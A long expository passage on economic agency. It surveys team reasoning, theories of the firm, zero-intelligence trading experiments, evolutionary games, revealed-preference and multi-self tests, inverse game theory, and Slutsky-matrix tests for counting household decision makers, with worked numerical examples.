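Gold and Sugden (2007) set out this reasoning formally in *Theories of Team Agency*. Their argument works only if all the members identify with the group, they all want the same thing for it, one combination of actions is best, and they all know this. They also apply it to the prisoner's dilemma, in which 40% to 50% of people typically cooperate when they play once, anonymously and for money. An individual can reason "I should defect", while a team can reason "we should not both defect". Gold and Sugden argue that these conclusions don't contradict each other, because they come from separate lines of reasoning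 that assume different agents.

Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma is weaker evidence for team reasoning than choosing High in Hi-Lo is, since altruism could also explain cooperation. Choosing High isn't decisive evidence either. Gold and Sugden acknowledge that most plausible theories of imperfect rationality also predict it, because High has the larger payoff. Unlike those theories, team reasoning explains the choice without assuming that the players are imperfectly rational.

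Team reasoning doesn't explain when people should think as a team. Susan Hurley argued in 1989 that rationality doesn't require the individual to be the unit that chooses, so people can ask which unit they should belong to. Michael Bacharach treated this as a psychological question, since people may see the same situation as a problem for "me" or for "us". Gold and Colman doubt that anyone can show that identifying with a group is rational, and think moral arguments are more promising. A team whose members want different things also needs some way to decide what is best for it, which brings back the problems Arrow found.

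A person who reasons as part of a team can act as an individual at other times. Hofmeyr and Ross, in *Team Agency and Conditional Games*, describe people as participating in several levels of economic agency, sometimes pursuing their own utility and sometimes that of a group they temporarily identify with. A couple might choose a house as a team and then bargain over the housework as two individuals.

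## The view that agents are produced by stable arrangements

Some economists and philosophers think that, for many agents, a stable pattern of behaviour comes first, and the agent is whatever consistent chooser an observer can infer from it. For example, a couple who bargain over the housework may settle into a routine in which one cooks, the other cleans, and neither gains by stopping. A neighbour could predict what this household will do and might even describe its preferences, but the household behaves consistently only because the routine lasts. Economists usually work in the other direction, starting with agents and deriving an equilibrium from them.

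### The firm as a meeting point for contracts

Economists long treated a firm as a single agent that maximizes profit. In *Theory of the Firm*, Jensen and Meckling (1976) complained that this made the firm a "black box", because nobody had explained how people with conflicting aims come to maximize profit together. They describe a firm as a legal fiction, meaning that the law treats it as an individual although it isn't one. In their view it is a nexus of contracts, where agreements with workers, suppliers, lenders and customers meet. They see the firm's behaviour as the equilibrium these people reach, just as a price is the outcome of trading in a market. They therefore consider it as misleading to attribute intentions to a firm as to the wheat market.

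Suppose a woman owns and runs a business. If she buys £10,000 of unnecessary office furniture, she bears the whole cost. If she sells 40% of the shares and stays on as manager, the same furniture costs her only £6,000, so she is more likely to buy it. Investors who foresee this will pay less for the shares, which gives her a reason to accept audits and limits on her spending. But these checks cost money, so some waste remains. An economist who treats the firm as one agent will see it fail to maximize its value, even though everyone involved is doing the best they can.

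Jensen and Meckling do not treat the firm as an agent, but they still treat people as agents because they assume that every individual maximizes. This brings them close to the view that persons are the real agents.

Gindis (2009), in *From Fictions and Aggregates to Real Entities*, replies that they overlook what the law does. If twenty people each made a contract with all the others, they would need 190 contracts. If each made one with the firm instead, they would need only twenty, but the firm would have to be able to make contracts. The law makes this possible by letting a firm own property, sue and be sued. It also stops a shareholder's personal creditors from seizing the firm's machines. Gindis argues that people could not have arranged this protection through private contracts alone, although he acknowledges that legal scholars disagree.

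Gindis also points out that a firm can outlive all its original members. New employees learn its routines from old ones, so its knowledge and habits persist. Belonging to the firm also changes what each employee can do. He concludes that the firm is a real entity, and that calling it a legal fiction does not disprove its existence.

This is a good reply to the claim that a firm is only a name. But a company can own property for a century while its board keeps reversing its own decisions, so a real entity is not necessarily an economic agent. The persistence that Gindis describes also matters because competition can shape a firm's behaviour only if that behaviour lasts long enough to bring the firm gains or losses.

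### How circumstances can replace reasoning

Armen Alchian argued in 1950 that competition can make firms look rational even if their managers are guessing. He imagined thousands of drivers leaving Chicago on randomly chosen roads, only one of which had petrol stations. After a while, only the cars on that road would still be moving. An observer might credit their drivers with foresight, although they had only been lucky. Similarly, managers facing an uncertain future often can't know which decision would maximize profit, but firms that keep losing money eventually close. An economist who knows what survival requires can predict what the remaining firms will be like without knowing what any manager was thinking.

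Gary Becker's 1962 argument about random shoppers relied on budgets instead of survival, and he also applied it to people who stick to their habits. A shopper with £12 who always buys ten apples at £1 each can afford only six when the price rises to £2, so she buys fewer without having reconsidered anything.

Natural selection can have a similar effect on animals. Ross considers a starfish a proper agent because it pursues prey and flees from predators, even though it has no brain to work out what to do.

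In 1994 the political theorists Debra Satz and John Ferejohn used this idea to explain why rational-choice theory works better in some areas than in others. They argued that the theory is most convincing where circumstances tightly constrain what people can do, so it explains firms in competitive markets better than consumers, and political parties better than voters. A firm that ignores profit may go bankrupt, and a party that ignores votes loses office, but a shopper who buys a jam they dislike can buy it again next week. Where the constraints are tight, the theorist can work out an agent's interests from its position, since a new party leader, for example, will need votes just as the previous one did, whatever their personality.

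If Satz and Ferejohn are right, we may learn more from a successful rational-choice model about the pressures on an agent than about its mind. The model should then also become less reliable when those pressures weaken, for example when a firm gains a monopoly and can afford to waste money.

### Markets full of random traders

After the stock market crash of 1987, many reports blamed computer trading. Sunder (2023), in *The importance of structural rationality*, recalls doubting this and designing a course on the subject at Carnegie Mellon University. The students first traded by hand, then wrote programs to trade for them, and asked Sunder to enter a program of his own. He and Dhananjay Gode wrote one that used a single line of code to pick its prices at random.

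Gode and Sunder (1993) compared markets of such programs with markets of people. Each market had six buyers and six sellers, who traded in a continuous double auction. Buyers could announce bids and sellers asking prices at any time, and a trade took place whenever a bid met an asking price. Traders had information only about their own costs or values. One seller, for example, could supply a first unit at a cost of $34 and a second at $46, and kept the difference between the price and the cost. In the market that Sunder describes, supply and demand crossed at a price between $82 and $86.

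Some of the random programs could name any price up to $200. Others could not trade at a loss, so each buyer bid a random amount between zero and the unit's value to that buyer, and each seller asked a random amount between the unit's cost and $200. Neither kind remembered or learned anything.

Gode and Sunder measured each market's efficiency, which is the total gain from its trades as a share of the largest possible gain. If someone who values a unit at $120 buys it from someone who can supply it for $40, the gain is $80 whatever the price, because the price only divides the gain between them. Ladley (2012), in *Zero intelligence in economics and finance*, reviews the results, which came from five different patterns of supply and demand:

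| Traders | Efficiency | Prices |
|---|---|---|
| Business students | close to 99% | settled quickly near the predicted price |
| Random programs that could not trade at a loss | close to 99% | approached the predicted price but varied more |
| Random programs with no such limit | no more than about 90% | did not settle |

An example with two buyers shows why the ban on losses helps so much. One values a unit at $180 and the other at $80. If both bid at random up to $200, each is equally likely to bid higher. If they still bid at random but cannot bid more than the unit is worth to them, the first buyer bids higher 78% of the time. The unit then usually goes to the buyer who values it more, even though neither buyer tried to win.

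Random traders do less well in some markets. Suppose one buyer values a unit at £1, one seller can supply it at no cost, and many other sellers can supply it for 50p. Everyone names a price, and then the highest bid is matched with the lowest asking price. The 50p sellers cannot trade at a loss, but there are so many of them that one asks almost exactly 50p, and the buyer sometimes trades with that seller instead of the cheapest one. If the buyer and the cheapest seller each pick a price at random between nothing and £1, and everyone tries again until there is a trade, the buyer trades with the cheapest seller 60% of the time. Those trades produce a gain of £1 and the others produce 50p, so the average gain is 80p of the possible £1, or 80% efficiency. Sunder reports that about 80% was the lowest efficiency in a simple model of this kind.

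### What the random traders leave out

Gode and Sunder concluded that the auction's high efficiency comes largely from its structure and does not depend on the traders' motives, intelligence or learning. Gjerstad and Shachat dispute this in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*. Their objection concerns the rule against losses, which Gode and Sunder had called a budget constraint. A buyer with $50 may value a bushel of wheat at $5. The market's organizers can stop her from bidding $60, which she couldn't pay, but not $8, because they don't know what the wheat is worth to her. Only the buyer can avoid that loss, so Gjerstad and Shachat argue that the rule describes a trader's rationality and not the structure of the market. Since the programs without the rule did worse, they conclude that traders' behaviour is essential to efficiency.

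They also deny that prices converged with random traders. In a typical trading period, the standard deviation of prices was about 8.5 with random traders and 1.7 with people. The random traders' prices varied less as the most profitable trades took place, but swung widely again when the next period began. When Gjerstad simulated traders who used past offers to estimate how likely a price was to succeed, the standard deviation was also about 1.7.

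Sunder later accepted part of this criticism, describing the refusal to trade at a loss as a form of individual rationality so weak that it hardly differs from a budget rule. The experiments therefore show that an efficient market requires very little rationality from each trader, but not that it requires none, since a program that never accepts a loss has at least one consistent preference, even if the rest of its behaviour is random.

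The experiments are still a good reason not to infer much about traders from an efficient market. Economists made a similar inference from the finding that, in laboratory markets, a legal maximum price can affect trading even when it is above the price that would prevail anyway. They attributed this to people changing their strategies. Ladley reports that when Gode and Sunder repeated these experiments in 2004 with random traders, which had no strategies to change, five of the seven effects appeared again.

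### Strategies that outlast the players

In evolutionary game theory, players do not even need to make choices. Individuals inherit or copy a strategy, and strategies that do well become more common. Ross describes the strategies as the real players of these games and individuals as their temporary carriers.

In a standard example, animals meet in pairs over food worth 2 units. Hawks always fight for it, and doves share it or give way. When two hawks meet, one wins the food and the other loses 4 units from injury, so they average −1 each. When a hawk meets a dove, the hawk gets 2 and the dove gets nothing. Two doves get 1 each.

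If half the animals are hawks, a hawk averages

0.5 × (−1) + 0.5 × 2 = 0.5

and a dove averages

0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5

so neither strategy spreads at the other's expense. If hawks increase to 60%, they average 0.2 and doves average 0.4, so doves leave more offspring and the population returns to an even split. It is a stable state although no animal has compared the two strategies.

The example leaves open what the agent is. Half the animals might always fight, or every animal might fight half the time, and the pattern of fights across the population would look the same. Ross argues that the proper players of such games are lineages, because the standard models do not let an individual add anything it learns during its life. Some economists have concluded that models of society could also do without individual selves. Ross thinks this goes too far, because selves may help keep social behaviour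 stable.

### Persons as solutions to a coordination problem

Ross distinguishes a human organism, which is born, from a person, who develops as others teach the organism to behave predictably. People need to be predictable because most of what they do affects several others at once. If you support a colleague's candidate for a committee, you also send a message to the candidate, the candidate's rivals and anyone who hears about it later. Nobody could work out the best response to all these people. People also can't fully predict themselves, because much of their behaviour depends on brain processes they can't observe.

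According to Ross, people deal with this by telling a fairly consistent story about who they are and acting in line with it. Others help enforce the story by smiling when someone behaves in character and frowning or no longer talking when someone doesn't. These reactions take almost no effort, but people care about them a great deal. Parents begin the process and friends take over. Being consistent makes a person less flexible, but people prefer to deal with someone they can predict. A person is a coordinating equilibrium in the sense that staying in character is usually to their advantage as long as others do the same.

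Institutions add stronger pressure. Ross expects most of his readers to save enough for a comfortable retirement, but thinks they would give in to temptation and abandon their plans in wholly unfamiliar surroundings. Someone who keeps overspending gets a worse credit rating, and then perhaps a call from the bank. These institutions can't turn a person into an economic agent, but they can bring their behaviour close enough to an agent's for economists to make useful predictions. The consistency that economists attribute to savers therefore depends partly on the savers' surroundings.

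The account seems circular, because other people have to enforce a person's story, and they must already be persons. It also seems to need players with preferences before any game can produce a self. Ross answers that human organisms could play simpler games before they became persons, as other social animals do. Infants, who differ little from one another, still start this way. As a child learns a culture, its preference ordering changes, which in Ross's view makes it a new agent.

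Adults can go through the same process on a smaller scale. Ross imagines a photographer from Texas who drives into a Maasai herder's cow. They have to settle who will pay, but neither knows what the other wants. While finding out, they watch old episodes of Monty Python together, and the Texan comes to enjoy them partly by noticing when the herder laughs. Their preferences have changed by the time they discuss the cow, so in the model they settle the dispute as two new agents. Ross proposes treating the first meeting as a game whose outcome determines who plays the second. In the strictest version, the original players foresee this and care about how the later ones will fare.

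Ross's account explains how people could become consistent without assuming that they start that way, though it is harder to test. It predicts that people will be less consistent in unfamiliar surroundings, but so does the simpler idea that people make more mistakes when they are new to something. A better test would compare equally experienced people who face different social pressures.

### When a stable pattern misleads

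The same environment can support more than one stable pattern. Suppose people in a large population meet at random to play Hi-Lo, where matching on High pays 2 each and matching on Low pays 1, and copy whichever choice has been earning more. High earns more on average if more than a third of them already choose it, and Low earns more if fewer do. Two populations with identical people and payoffs can therefore settle on opposite choices if they start differently. An observer who saw people choosing Low and inferred that they prefer it would be wrong, since everyone would be better off if they all chose High.

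Survival doesn't show that anyone is optimizing either. In Alchian's account, a firm survives if it makes a profit, even if it could make a larger one. If every bakery in a town earns £10,000 a year and a better method would earn £50,000, they can all survive until somebody tries that method. Selection can also settle on a state that is bad for everyone. The evenly split population of hawks and doves averages 0.5 units per meeting, while a population of only doves would average 1. The all-dove population would not last, because a single hawk would get 2 at every meeting and its strategy would spread.

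Institutions do not always make people more consistent, either. In mid-2007, Ross wrote that the American housing boom had let people spend beyond their means for a few years, and he expected credit ratings, banks and, if necessary, the Federal Reserve to correct them. The correction turned into a financial crisis. Lenders had helped people to overspend in the first place, and they have little reason to make borrowers more patient when they profit from their impatience.

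The most serious problem arises when conditions change. People and random traders achieved almost the same efficiency while supply and demand stayed fixed, but only people could use what they had learned from one period to the next. Ladley notes that a maximum price above the market price has no effect on what people pay if it is introduced after they have learned the market price. Gjerstad and Shachat give an example from outside the laboratory, Hurricane Katrina, which closed nine refineries in 2005 and unsettled American fuel prices for months. They point out that economists have no theory of how prices settle after such a shock.

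Alchian's successful drivers would also run out of petrol if someone moved the petrol stations to another road, because they would carry on along the old one. Some of the drivers stranded on the other road could then set off again. An economist who had credited the successful drivers with foresight would wrongly expect them to change roads.

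## How much choices and equilibria can reveal about who chose

Anyone who credits Alchian's surviving drivers with foresight is reading too much into a pattern of behaviour. An economist who infers from behaviour which units are the agents runs the same risk, and the five views first disagree about this inference. If consistent choice is all it takes to be an agent, choices should show where one agent ends and the next begins. But someone who thinks that persons are the real agents can count the people first and then look at their choices.

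### Testing a single shopper

In 1967 Sydney Afriat worked out when a finite list of purchases could have come from one consumer with a utility function. Economists now state his condition as the generalized axiom of revealed preference. A shopper reveals a preference for one basket over another by buying it when the other cost no more. Under the axiom, if a chain of these preferences leads from basket A to basket B, then A cannot have been cheaper than B when the shopper bought B. Because the axiom applies to chains, it rules out cycles that the weak axiom allows.

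Carol and Dan each spend £10 a week on tea and coffee. In the first week a packet of tea costs £1 and a packet of coffee £2, and in the second week the prices are reversed.

| Shopper | First week | Second week |
|---|---|---|
| Carol | 4 tea, 3 coffee | 3 tea, 4 coffee |
| Dan | 2 tea, 4 coffee | 4 tea, 2 coffee |

Carol satisfies the axiom. In either week, the other week's basket would have cost her £11, so she never turned down a basket she could afford. Dan violates it, because the other week's basket would have cost him only £8 each time. He revealed a preference for the first basket over the second, and then for the second over the first.

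Afriat proved that a list of purchases satisfies the axiom exactly when some utility function makes every purchase the best the shopper could afford. The function must rise with the amount consumed. Without that requirement, any list of purchases would fit, because a shopper who is indifferent to everything could choose any basket.

To check a list, an economist looks for a utility level U for each purchase and a positive number λ, which represents the value of an extra pound to the shopper at the time. For every two purchases s and t, these must satisfy

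Uₛ ≤ Uₜ + λₜ × (cost of basket s at the prices of t − amount spent at t)

For Carol the bracket is always +1, so U = 0 and λ = 1 will do for both weeks. For Dan it is always −2, which gives

U₂ ≤ U₁ − 2λ₁

U₁ ≤ U₂ − 2λ₂

Adding these gives 0 ≤ −2(λ₁ + λ₂), which is impossible for positive numbers.

Passing the test means little if the shopper had little chance of failing. In 1987 Stephen Bronars proposed measuring that chance by how often one of Becker's random shoppers would fail. With Carol's prices and budgets, a shopper fails only by buying less than 3⅓ packets of tea in the first week and less than 3⅓ of coffee in the second. A shopper who picks at random along each budget line has a one-in-three chance of doing each, and so passes eight times in nine.

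If Carol had £25 to spend in the second week, she could not fail the test. Any £25 basket that week would have cost at least £12.50 in the first week, when she had only £10. Real spending records often have this weakness, because incomes tend to grow while relative prices change slowly.

A pass also doesn't show that there was only one shopper. Carol's list would pass even if her sister bought the second basket. Dan's list would pass too if he bought only the first basket and a flatmate bought the second, because his list would then contain one purchase, and the test can only find a contradiction between two or more. An economist therefore has to decide which purchases to treat as one shopper's before running the test.

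### Adding agents until the choices fit

An economist who can add agents freely, each with its own ranking of the options, can explain any record of choices. In *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales*, Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2002) consider someone who chooses one option from every possible menu drawn from n options. They prove that n − 1 rankings are always enough for each choice to be the best on its menu according to at least one of them.

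The proof starts with an option, b, that the person doesn't choose from the full menu. For each of the other n − 1 options, it uses a ranking that puts that option first and b second. If the person chooses anything except b from a menu, the ranking headed by that option explains the choice. If the person chooses b, the menu isn't the full one, so at least one other option is missing, and the ranking headed by a missing option puts b above everything else on the menu.

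Two rankings are therefore enough to account for the recorded choices among the apple, the banana and the cherry, as they would be for any set of choices among three fruits. If the chooser would take the apple when offered all three, one ranking can be apple, banana, cherry, and the other can be the reverse. These could be the rankings of the two flatmates who shared the fruit bowl.

Longer records of choices can be more informative. Kalai and colleagues also prove that as the number of options, n, grows, the share of possible choice patterns that fewer than n − 1 rankings can explain shrinks towards zero. Twenty options make over a million menus. If two rankings explained someone's choices from all of them, that would be a real regularity, because random choices would almost certainly take far more rankings to explain.

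Even then, the smallest number of rankings that explains the choices may not be the number of agents. In one example from Kalai and colleagues, a diner chooses chicken when the menu offers steak and chicken, but steak when it also offers frog's legs. Two rankings explain this, but so does one diner who takes frog's legs as a sign of a good kitchen. In another, a guest always takes the second-largest slice of cake. With 16 slices, it takes four rankings to explain the guest's choices, although the obvious explanation is a single guest who likes cake and doesn't want to look greedy. For a voter who always picks the middle candidate from a field of up to 400, it would take more than 280. Kalai and colleagues call their approach crude, and agree that an economist who knows the chooser's motives should use them.

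In these examples, one ranking governs each choice. The selves might instead make every decision together, using a fixed rule to combine their preferences. Ambrus and Rozen (2015) show in *Rationalising Choice with Multi-self Models* that even an economist who knows the rule can typically fit any choices if the model can include any number of selves.

 

A limit on the number of selves can make such a model testable again. Ambrus and Rozen count how often a record of choices breaks the rule that an option chosen from one menu is also chosen from any smaller menu that contains it. The number of violations that a model is guaranteed to accommodate rises in proportion to the number of selves. If a record contains more violations than that, the model may fail to explain it. They conclude that researchers need reliable information about the number of selves from a source other than the choices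 themselves.

### Any choices can come from a game

In a game tree, players move one after another, and each branch ends in an outcome. Economists solve the game by backward induction, starting with the last player's best move and working back to the first. Bossert and Sprumont (2013), in *Every Choice Function is Backwards-Induction Rationalizable*, prove that for any pattern of choices from menus, there is a game tree whose solution matches the choice from each menu once the outcomes not on that menu are removed.

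A small game tree reproduces the fruit record. Ann moves first and can either choose the apple or leave the decision to Bob, who then chooses between the banana and the cherry. Ann ranks the cherry first, then the apple, then the banana. Bob prefers the banana to the cherry.

- With all three fruits, Bob would pick the banana, so Ann settles on the apple.
- With only the apple and the banana, she again settles on the apple.
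- With only the apple and the cherry, she leaves it to Bob, who has to pick the cherry.
- With only the banana and the cherry, Bob picks the banana.

Both players are consistent throughout, and neither player's ranking changes. Unlike the two flatmates, Ann and Bob jointly determine the result even when only one of them has a real choice.

With larger trees, an option can even lose to each of two others in a pair but win when all three are available. Later papers removed two restrictions. *Every choice correspondence is backwards-induction rationalizable* (Rehbeck, 2014) allows ties, and *Every random choice rule is backwards-induction rationalizable* (Li and Tang, 2017) allows choices that vary at random.

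The theorem depends on letting the economist invent both the players and the tree. Bossert and Sprumont note that earlier work found testable conditions when the tree and the players are fixed in advance, or when each outcome may appear only once in the tree. Observed choices can therefore contradict a theory of who moves when, but not the claim that some group of consistent agents produced them.

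### One equilibrium, one agent or two

Equilibria raise the same problem. Two bakeries each decide whether to open on Sundays, and an economist sees that both open. Let a and b be the payoffs of the first and second bakery, with the first bakery's action written first. If they are separate players in a Nash equilibrium, neither gains by closing alone:

a(open, open) ≥ a(closed, open)

b(open, open) ≥ b(open, closed)

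If one owner runs both bakeries, a single payoff v must satisfy three inequalities:

v(open, open) ≥ v(closed, open)

v(open, open) ≥ v(open, closed)

v(open, open) ≥ v(closed, closed)

The third is the difference between the two explanations, because a single owner can close both bakeries at once, while a separate owner can close only one.

If every payoff is zero, all five inequalities hold, so one observation can't rule out either explanation. This is still true if ties are forbidden, because a payoff of 1 when both open and 0 otherwise satisfies every inequality strictly, whether one owner receives it or two owners each do.

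Information about profits could settle whether the bakeries share an owner. Suppose each bakery makes £100 when both open and £110 when both close, because customers then come on Saturday. If only one opens, it makes £130 and the other makes £60. Separate owners who care about profit will both open. A single owner would close both and make £220 instead of £200, so seeing both open would be evidence against a single owner. This inference assumes that the owner cares only about profit.

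Inverse game theory looks for payoffs that would make observed behaviour an equilibrium. Goktas, Greenwald and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Inverse Multiagent Learning*, point out that all-zero payoffs solve every such problem. Researchers therefore usually restrict the payoffs to a family with a few adjustable numbers. Goktas and colleagues propose a method with two competing procedures. One adjusts the payoffs to minimise what players could gain by changing their observed actions, while the other searches for the changes that would gain each player the most. If no player can gain by changing actions, the observed behaviour is an equilibrium under those payoffs.

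Goktas and colleagues' method for inferring players' payoffs from equilibria works quickly for a large class of games, and it predicted prices in Spanish electricity markets better than a standard statistical forecast. But a method can predict well without finding the true payoffs. Goktas and colleagues say these can't be recovered unless each possible set of payoffs leads to a different equilibrium, which is rarely the case. Their method also starts from a given list of players, so it can estimate the payoffs of two bakeries but can't discover that they have the same owner.

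### Watching the same players in many games

An economist can learn more by seeing how the outcome changes when the players' options change. In *On the testable implications of collective choice theories*, Sprumont (2000) assumes the players' preferences can't be observed, and looks for preferences that would make the outcomes they choose in each game exactly that game's Nash equilibria.

Lee (2011), in *The Testable Implications of Zero-sum Games*, sets out the two conditions that Sprumont found necessary and sufficient. The first, persistence under contraction, requires players who choose an outcome in one game to choose it in any smaller game that still allows it. It also requires a player's choices to fit a single ranking when only that player has a decision to make. The second, persistence under expansion, requires players who choose the same outcome in two games to choose it in the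 game that gives each player all the options they had in either. Crescenzi (2025), in *A choice-based axiomatization of Nash equilibrium*, traces both conditions to standard requirements on one person's choices.

Outcomes can reveal a single owner when the available choices expand. Suppose a council first requires the second bakery to open on Sundays, and both open. It then requires the first to open instead, and again both open. When it drops the rules, both close. Separate owners with unchanged preferences can't explain this. Each has shown that opening is best when the other opens, so both opening is an equilibrium and should still be among the outcomes. A single owner who prefers closing both can explain it, because that was not possible until the rules were dropped.

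It is much harder to show that the owners are separate. If they have the profits given above and never close unless they have to, their behaviour also fits a single owner who likes to open as many bakeries as possible. Whenever two players with two actions each reach exactly one equilibrium in every such game, one ranking of the four outcomes can explain all their choices. Sprumont proves a related result for two players with any number of actions. If separate play leads to a single outcome in every game, the same behaviour also fits two players who cooperate by always picking an outcome that neither could improve on without hurting the other. Some cooperative behaviour, however, doesn't fit separate play.

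The bakeries' behaviour even fits owners with directly opposed interests, each caring only about doing better than the other. Lee shows that opposed interests add just one condition to Sprumont's two. If two outcomes of a game are equilibria, the outcomes that combine one player's action from the first with the other player's action from the second must be too. This condition is met automatically when every game has only one equilibrium. The same Sunday openings could therefore come from two profit-seekers, two rivals or one enthusiast.

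Failing Sprumont's test does not prove that there is a single agent, either. In Hi-Lo, a player who knows that the other can choose only Low will choose Low. Expansion then requires that both players sometimes choose Low when both are free to choose. If people always choose High, their choices fail the test for separate players and fit a single agent that likes High best. They may be reasoning as a team, but they may also be two individuals who have settled on the better equilibrium.

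The players might also fail because they are inconsistent as individuals. To check for this, Demuynck and Lauwers (2005) suggest that experimenters first screen each person with choices like those in Allais's puzzle, and then give the game only to people who pass. Their paper, *Nash rationalizability of collective choice over lotteries*, extends the test to players who choose at random with known probabilities.

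Sprumont's approach needs outcomes from many versions of a game, which are easier to get in a laboratory than in real markets. Economists who study real markets usually rely on differences between places instead. *Discerning Solution Concepts* (Kashaev and Salcedo, 2019) gives conditions under which researchers can use data on players' behaviour and circumstances to tell whether a particular form of play, such as Nash equilibrium, produced that behaviour.

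### What prices and incomes add

The Sonnenschein-Mantel-Debreu theorem shows that total demand can take nearly any form, which seemed to leave equilibrium theory with almost nothing to test. In *Testable Restrictions on the Equilibrium Manifold*, Brown and Matzkin (1996) found testable restrictions using different data. They suppose that an economist knows prices, each person's income and the total amount of every good at several times, but not what each person bought.

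Two weeks of data can be enough to reject the theory. Ann and Bob are the only people in an economy where tea and coffee prices are the same as those Carol and Dan faced. Ann's weekly income is £10 and Bob's is £13.

| Week | Tea price | Coffee price | Total tea | Total coffee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | £1 | £2 | 3 packets | 10 packets |
| Second | £2 | £1 | 10 packets | 3 packets |

In the first week Ann can't have bought more than 3 packets of tea, so she spent at least £7 on coffee. Whatever she bought would have cost at most £9.50 in the second week, when she had £10. By the same reasoning, her second basket would have cost at most £9.50 in the first week. So Ann violates the axiom, as Dan did, although nobody saw what she bought.

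The result depends on knowing the incomes. If the economist knew only the prices and totals, Ann might have had £20 in the first week and £3 in the second, and Bob the reverse. Neither could then have afforded in their poor week what they bought in their rich one, so the data would fit.

It also depends on treating Ann as the same agent in both weeks. On Ross's definition, a change in her tastes would make her a new agent, and two agents with one purchase each can't reveal inconsistent preferences. Brown and Matzkin therefore show how to test a given list of agents with lasting preferences, not how to find out who the agents are. Their general method is to write down inequalities like Afriat's for each person, treating utilities and purchases as unknowns, and eliminate the unknowns until only conditions on the observed data remain.

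Even these data don't show whether an equilibrium is stable. According to *Three Lectures on The Walrasian Hypotheses for Exchange Economies* (Brown, 1996), utility maximization is testable, but two further hypotheses are not. One is that no other equilibrium lies close to the observed one. The other is that prices would return to the observed equilibrium after a small disturbance, if they rose for goods in shortage and fell for goods in surplus. This complicates the view that stable arrangements produce agents, because an economist would need to see a disturbance, or know more about how prices adjust, to establish that an arrangement is stable.

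### Preferences and mistakes

All these tests assume that agents do what is best by their own preferences. If agents can also make mistakes, the same behaviour fits many more explanations. For example, someone who always loses at chess may be trying to win but playing badly, or may be losing on purpose.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, give this problem a precise form. They came to it from computer science, where researchers try to infer what people want by watching what they do. They describe a person by a reward function R, which scores each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns a reward function into behaviour. The planner includes all of the person's skills and biases. If π is the person's behaviour, an explanation is any pair with

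p(R) = π

Their first theorem is that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner connects the two. Behaviour alone therefore places no restriction on what the person wants, even if the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation. The proof simply uses a planner that produces the observed behaviour whatever the reward. For the chess player, three simple explanations always work:

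- The player wants nothing and makes these moves regardless.
- The player wants to make exactly these moves, and does so perfectly.
- The player wants to avoid exactly these moves, and always does the opposite of what would serve that aim.

Preferring the simplest explanation does not rule out the three above. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Any explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, and these three contain little else, so they are among the simplest available. A realistic explanation can also be reversed by putting a minus sign in front of both the reward and the planner, which adds almost nothing to the program's length. A player who wants to win but plays badly is then described as one who wants to lose but is bad at losing.

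They argue, but do not prove, that the realistic explanation is more complicated than the three simple ones, because it would have to specify the size of every bias. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The argument also assumes a programming language in which operations such as reversing a sign are short. But the reversal problem is serious even if the realistic explanation is simple, because an observer who acted on the reversed preferences would work against the person they meant to help.

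Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observers need "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Observation can't supply these. People often agree about what others want and when others are being irrational, so they must already share some of these assumptions.

Researchers have tried several assumptions about how people's choices relate to their preferences. The most common, noisy rationality, is that people make random mistakes but choose better options more often. In the usual version, the probability of choosing an option is proportional to e to the power of its value, so someone who takes an apple over a banana 73% of the time values it 1 unit more. This rules out a player who always does the opposite of what they want. But it treats systematic mistakes as preferences, so someone who oversleeps every day would appear to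 want to. Other researchers specify particular biases, such as steep discounting of the future, and estimate them together with the preferences. A third approach starts from noisy rationality and fits a flexible model of the person's planning to the data.

The number of agents an economist finds also depends on what they assume about mistakes. The fruit record alone can't show whether a mistake is more plausible than a second agent, but repeated choices from each pair would help. A noisily rational agent who takes the apple over the banana nine times in ten, and the banana over the cherry nine times in ten, should take the apple over the cherry about 99 times in 100. If the chooser instead takes the cherry over the apple nine times in ten, the economist can rule out a single noisily rational agent. There might then be two agents, or one person who compares fruit as the car buyer compared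 cars.

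## Tests that count decision makers in households and markets

An economist who knows people's choices and the prices they face, and who assumes something about how they decide together, can sometimes count the decision makers. Choices alone were not enough to tell how many people had been taking fruit from the bowl. Economists have tried this mainly in households, where they assume that couples don't waste resources, and in markets, where they assume that firms want profit.

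### What price responses reveal about a household

Suppose the price of coffee rises by a penny, and a household receives just enough money to afford its old basket. It might then buy slightly more tea. If the household is a single agent, a one-penny rise in the price of tea, compensated in the same way, must increase its coffee purchases by the same amount. Both responses are second derivatives of the same function, the minimum cost of reaching a given level of utility, and the order of differentiation doesn't matter.

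If q stands for quantities, p for prices and x for total spending, the compensated response of good i to the price of good j is

Sᵢⱼ = ∂qᵢ/∂pⱼ + qⱼ × ∂qᵢ/∂x

Economists arrange these responses in a square table called the Slutsky matrix. For a single agent, the table is symmetric, so Sᵢⱼ = Sⱼᵢ for every pair of goods.

Browning and Chiappori (1998), in *Efficient Intra-Household Allocations*, worked out what the table looks like for a couple. They assume only that the couple's decisions are efficient, meaning that neither partner could do better without the other doing worse. Ann and Bob then behave as if they were maximizing

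μU_Ann + (1 − μ)U_Bob

where μ is Ann's weight in their decisions. If μ never changes, they are indistinguishable from one agent, like Samuelson's family. But prices can change μ. Higher rents, for example, may weaken whichever partner would find it harder to leave. The table then becomes

Sᵢⱼ = (a symmetric part) + aᵢ × bⱼ

Here bⱼ is how far a compensated rise in the price of good j shifts the balance between the partners, and aᵢ is how far that shift changes purchases of good i. Every price affects the balance through the same number, μ, so the couple can depart from symmetry in only one way, called a deviation of rank one. A third decision maker adds another weight that can shift, which permits a deviation of rank two, and each further decision maker raises the permitted rank by one.

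With five goods, the test for a couple reduces to a short sum. Call the goods tea, coffee, bread, milk and everything else, number the first four from 1 to 4, and let Dᵢⱼ be the gap Sᵢⱼ − Sⱼᵢ. A single agent makes all six gaps among the first four goods zero. An efficient couple can produce gaps, but they must satisfy

D₁₂D₃₄ − D₁₃D₂₄ + D₁₄D₂₃ = 0

If D₂₄ is 2 and the other five gaps are 1, the sum is 1 − 2 + 1 = 0, which a couple could produce. If D₂₄ is 3 instead, the sum is −1, so there must be at least three decision makers. With only four goods, no set of gaps could rule out a couple, and ruling out three people takes at least seven goods.

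### Singles, couples and grown children

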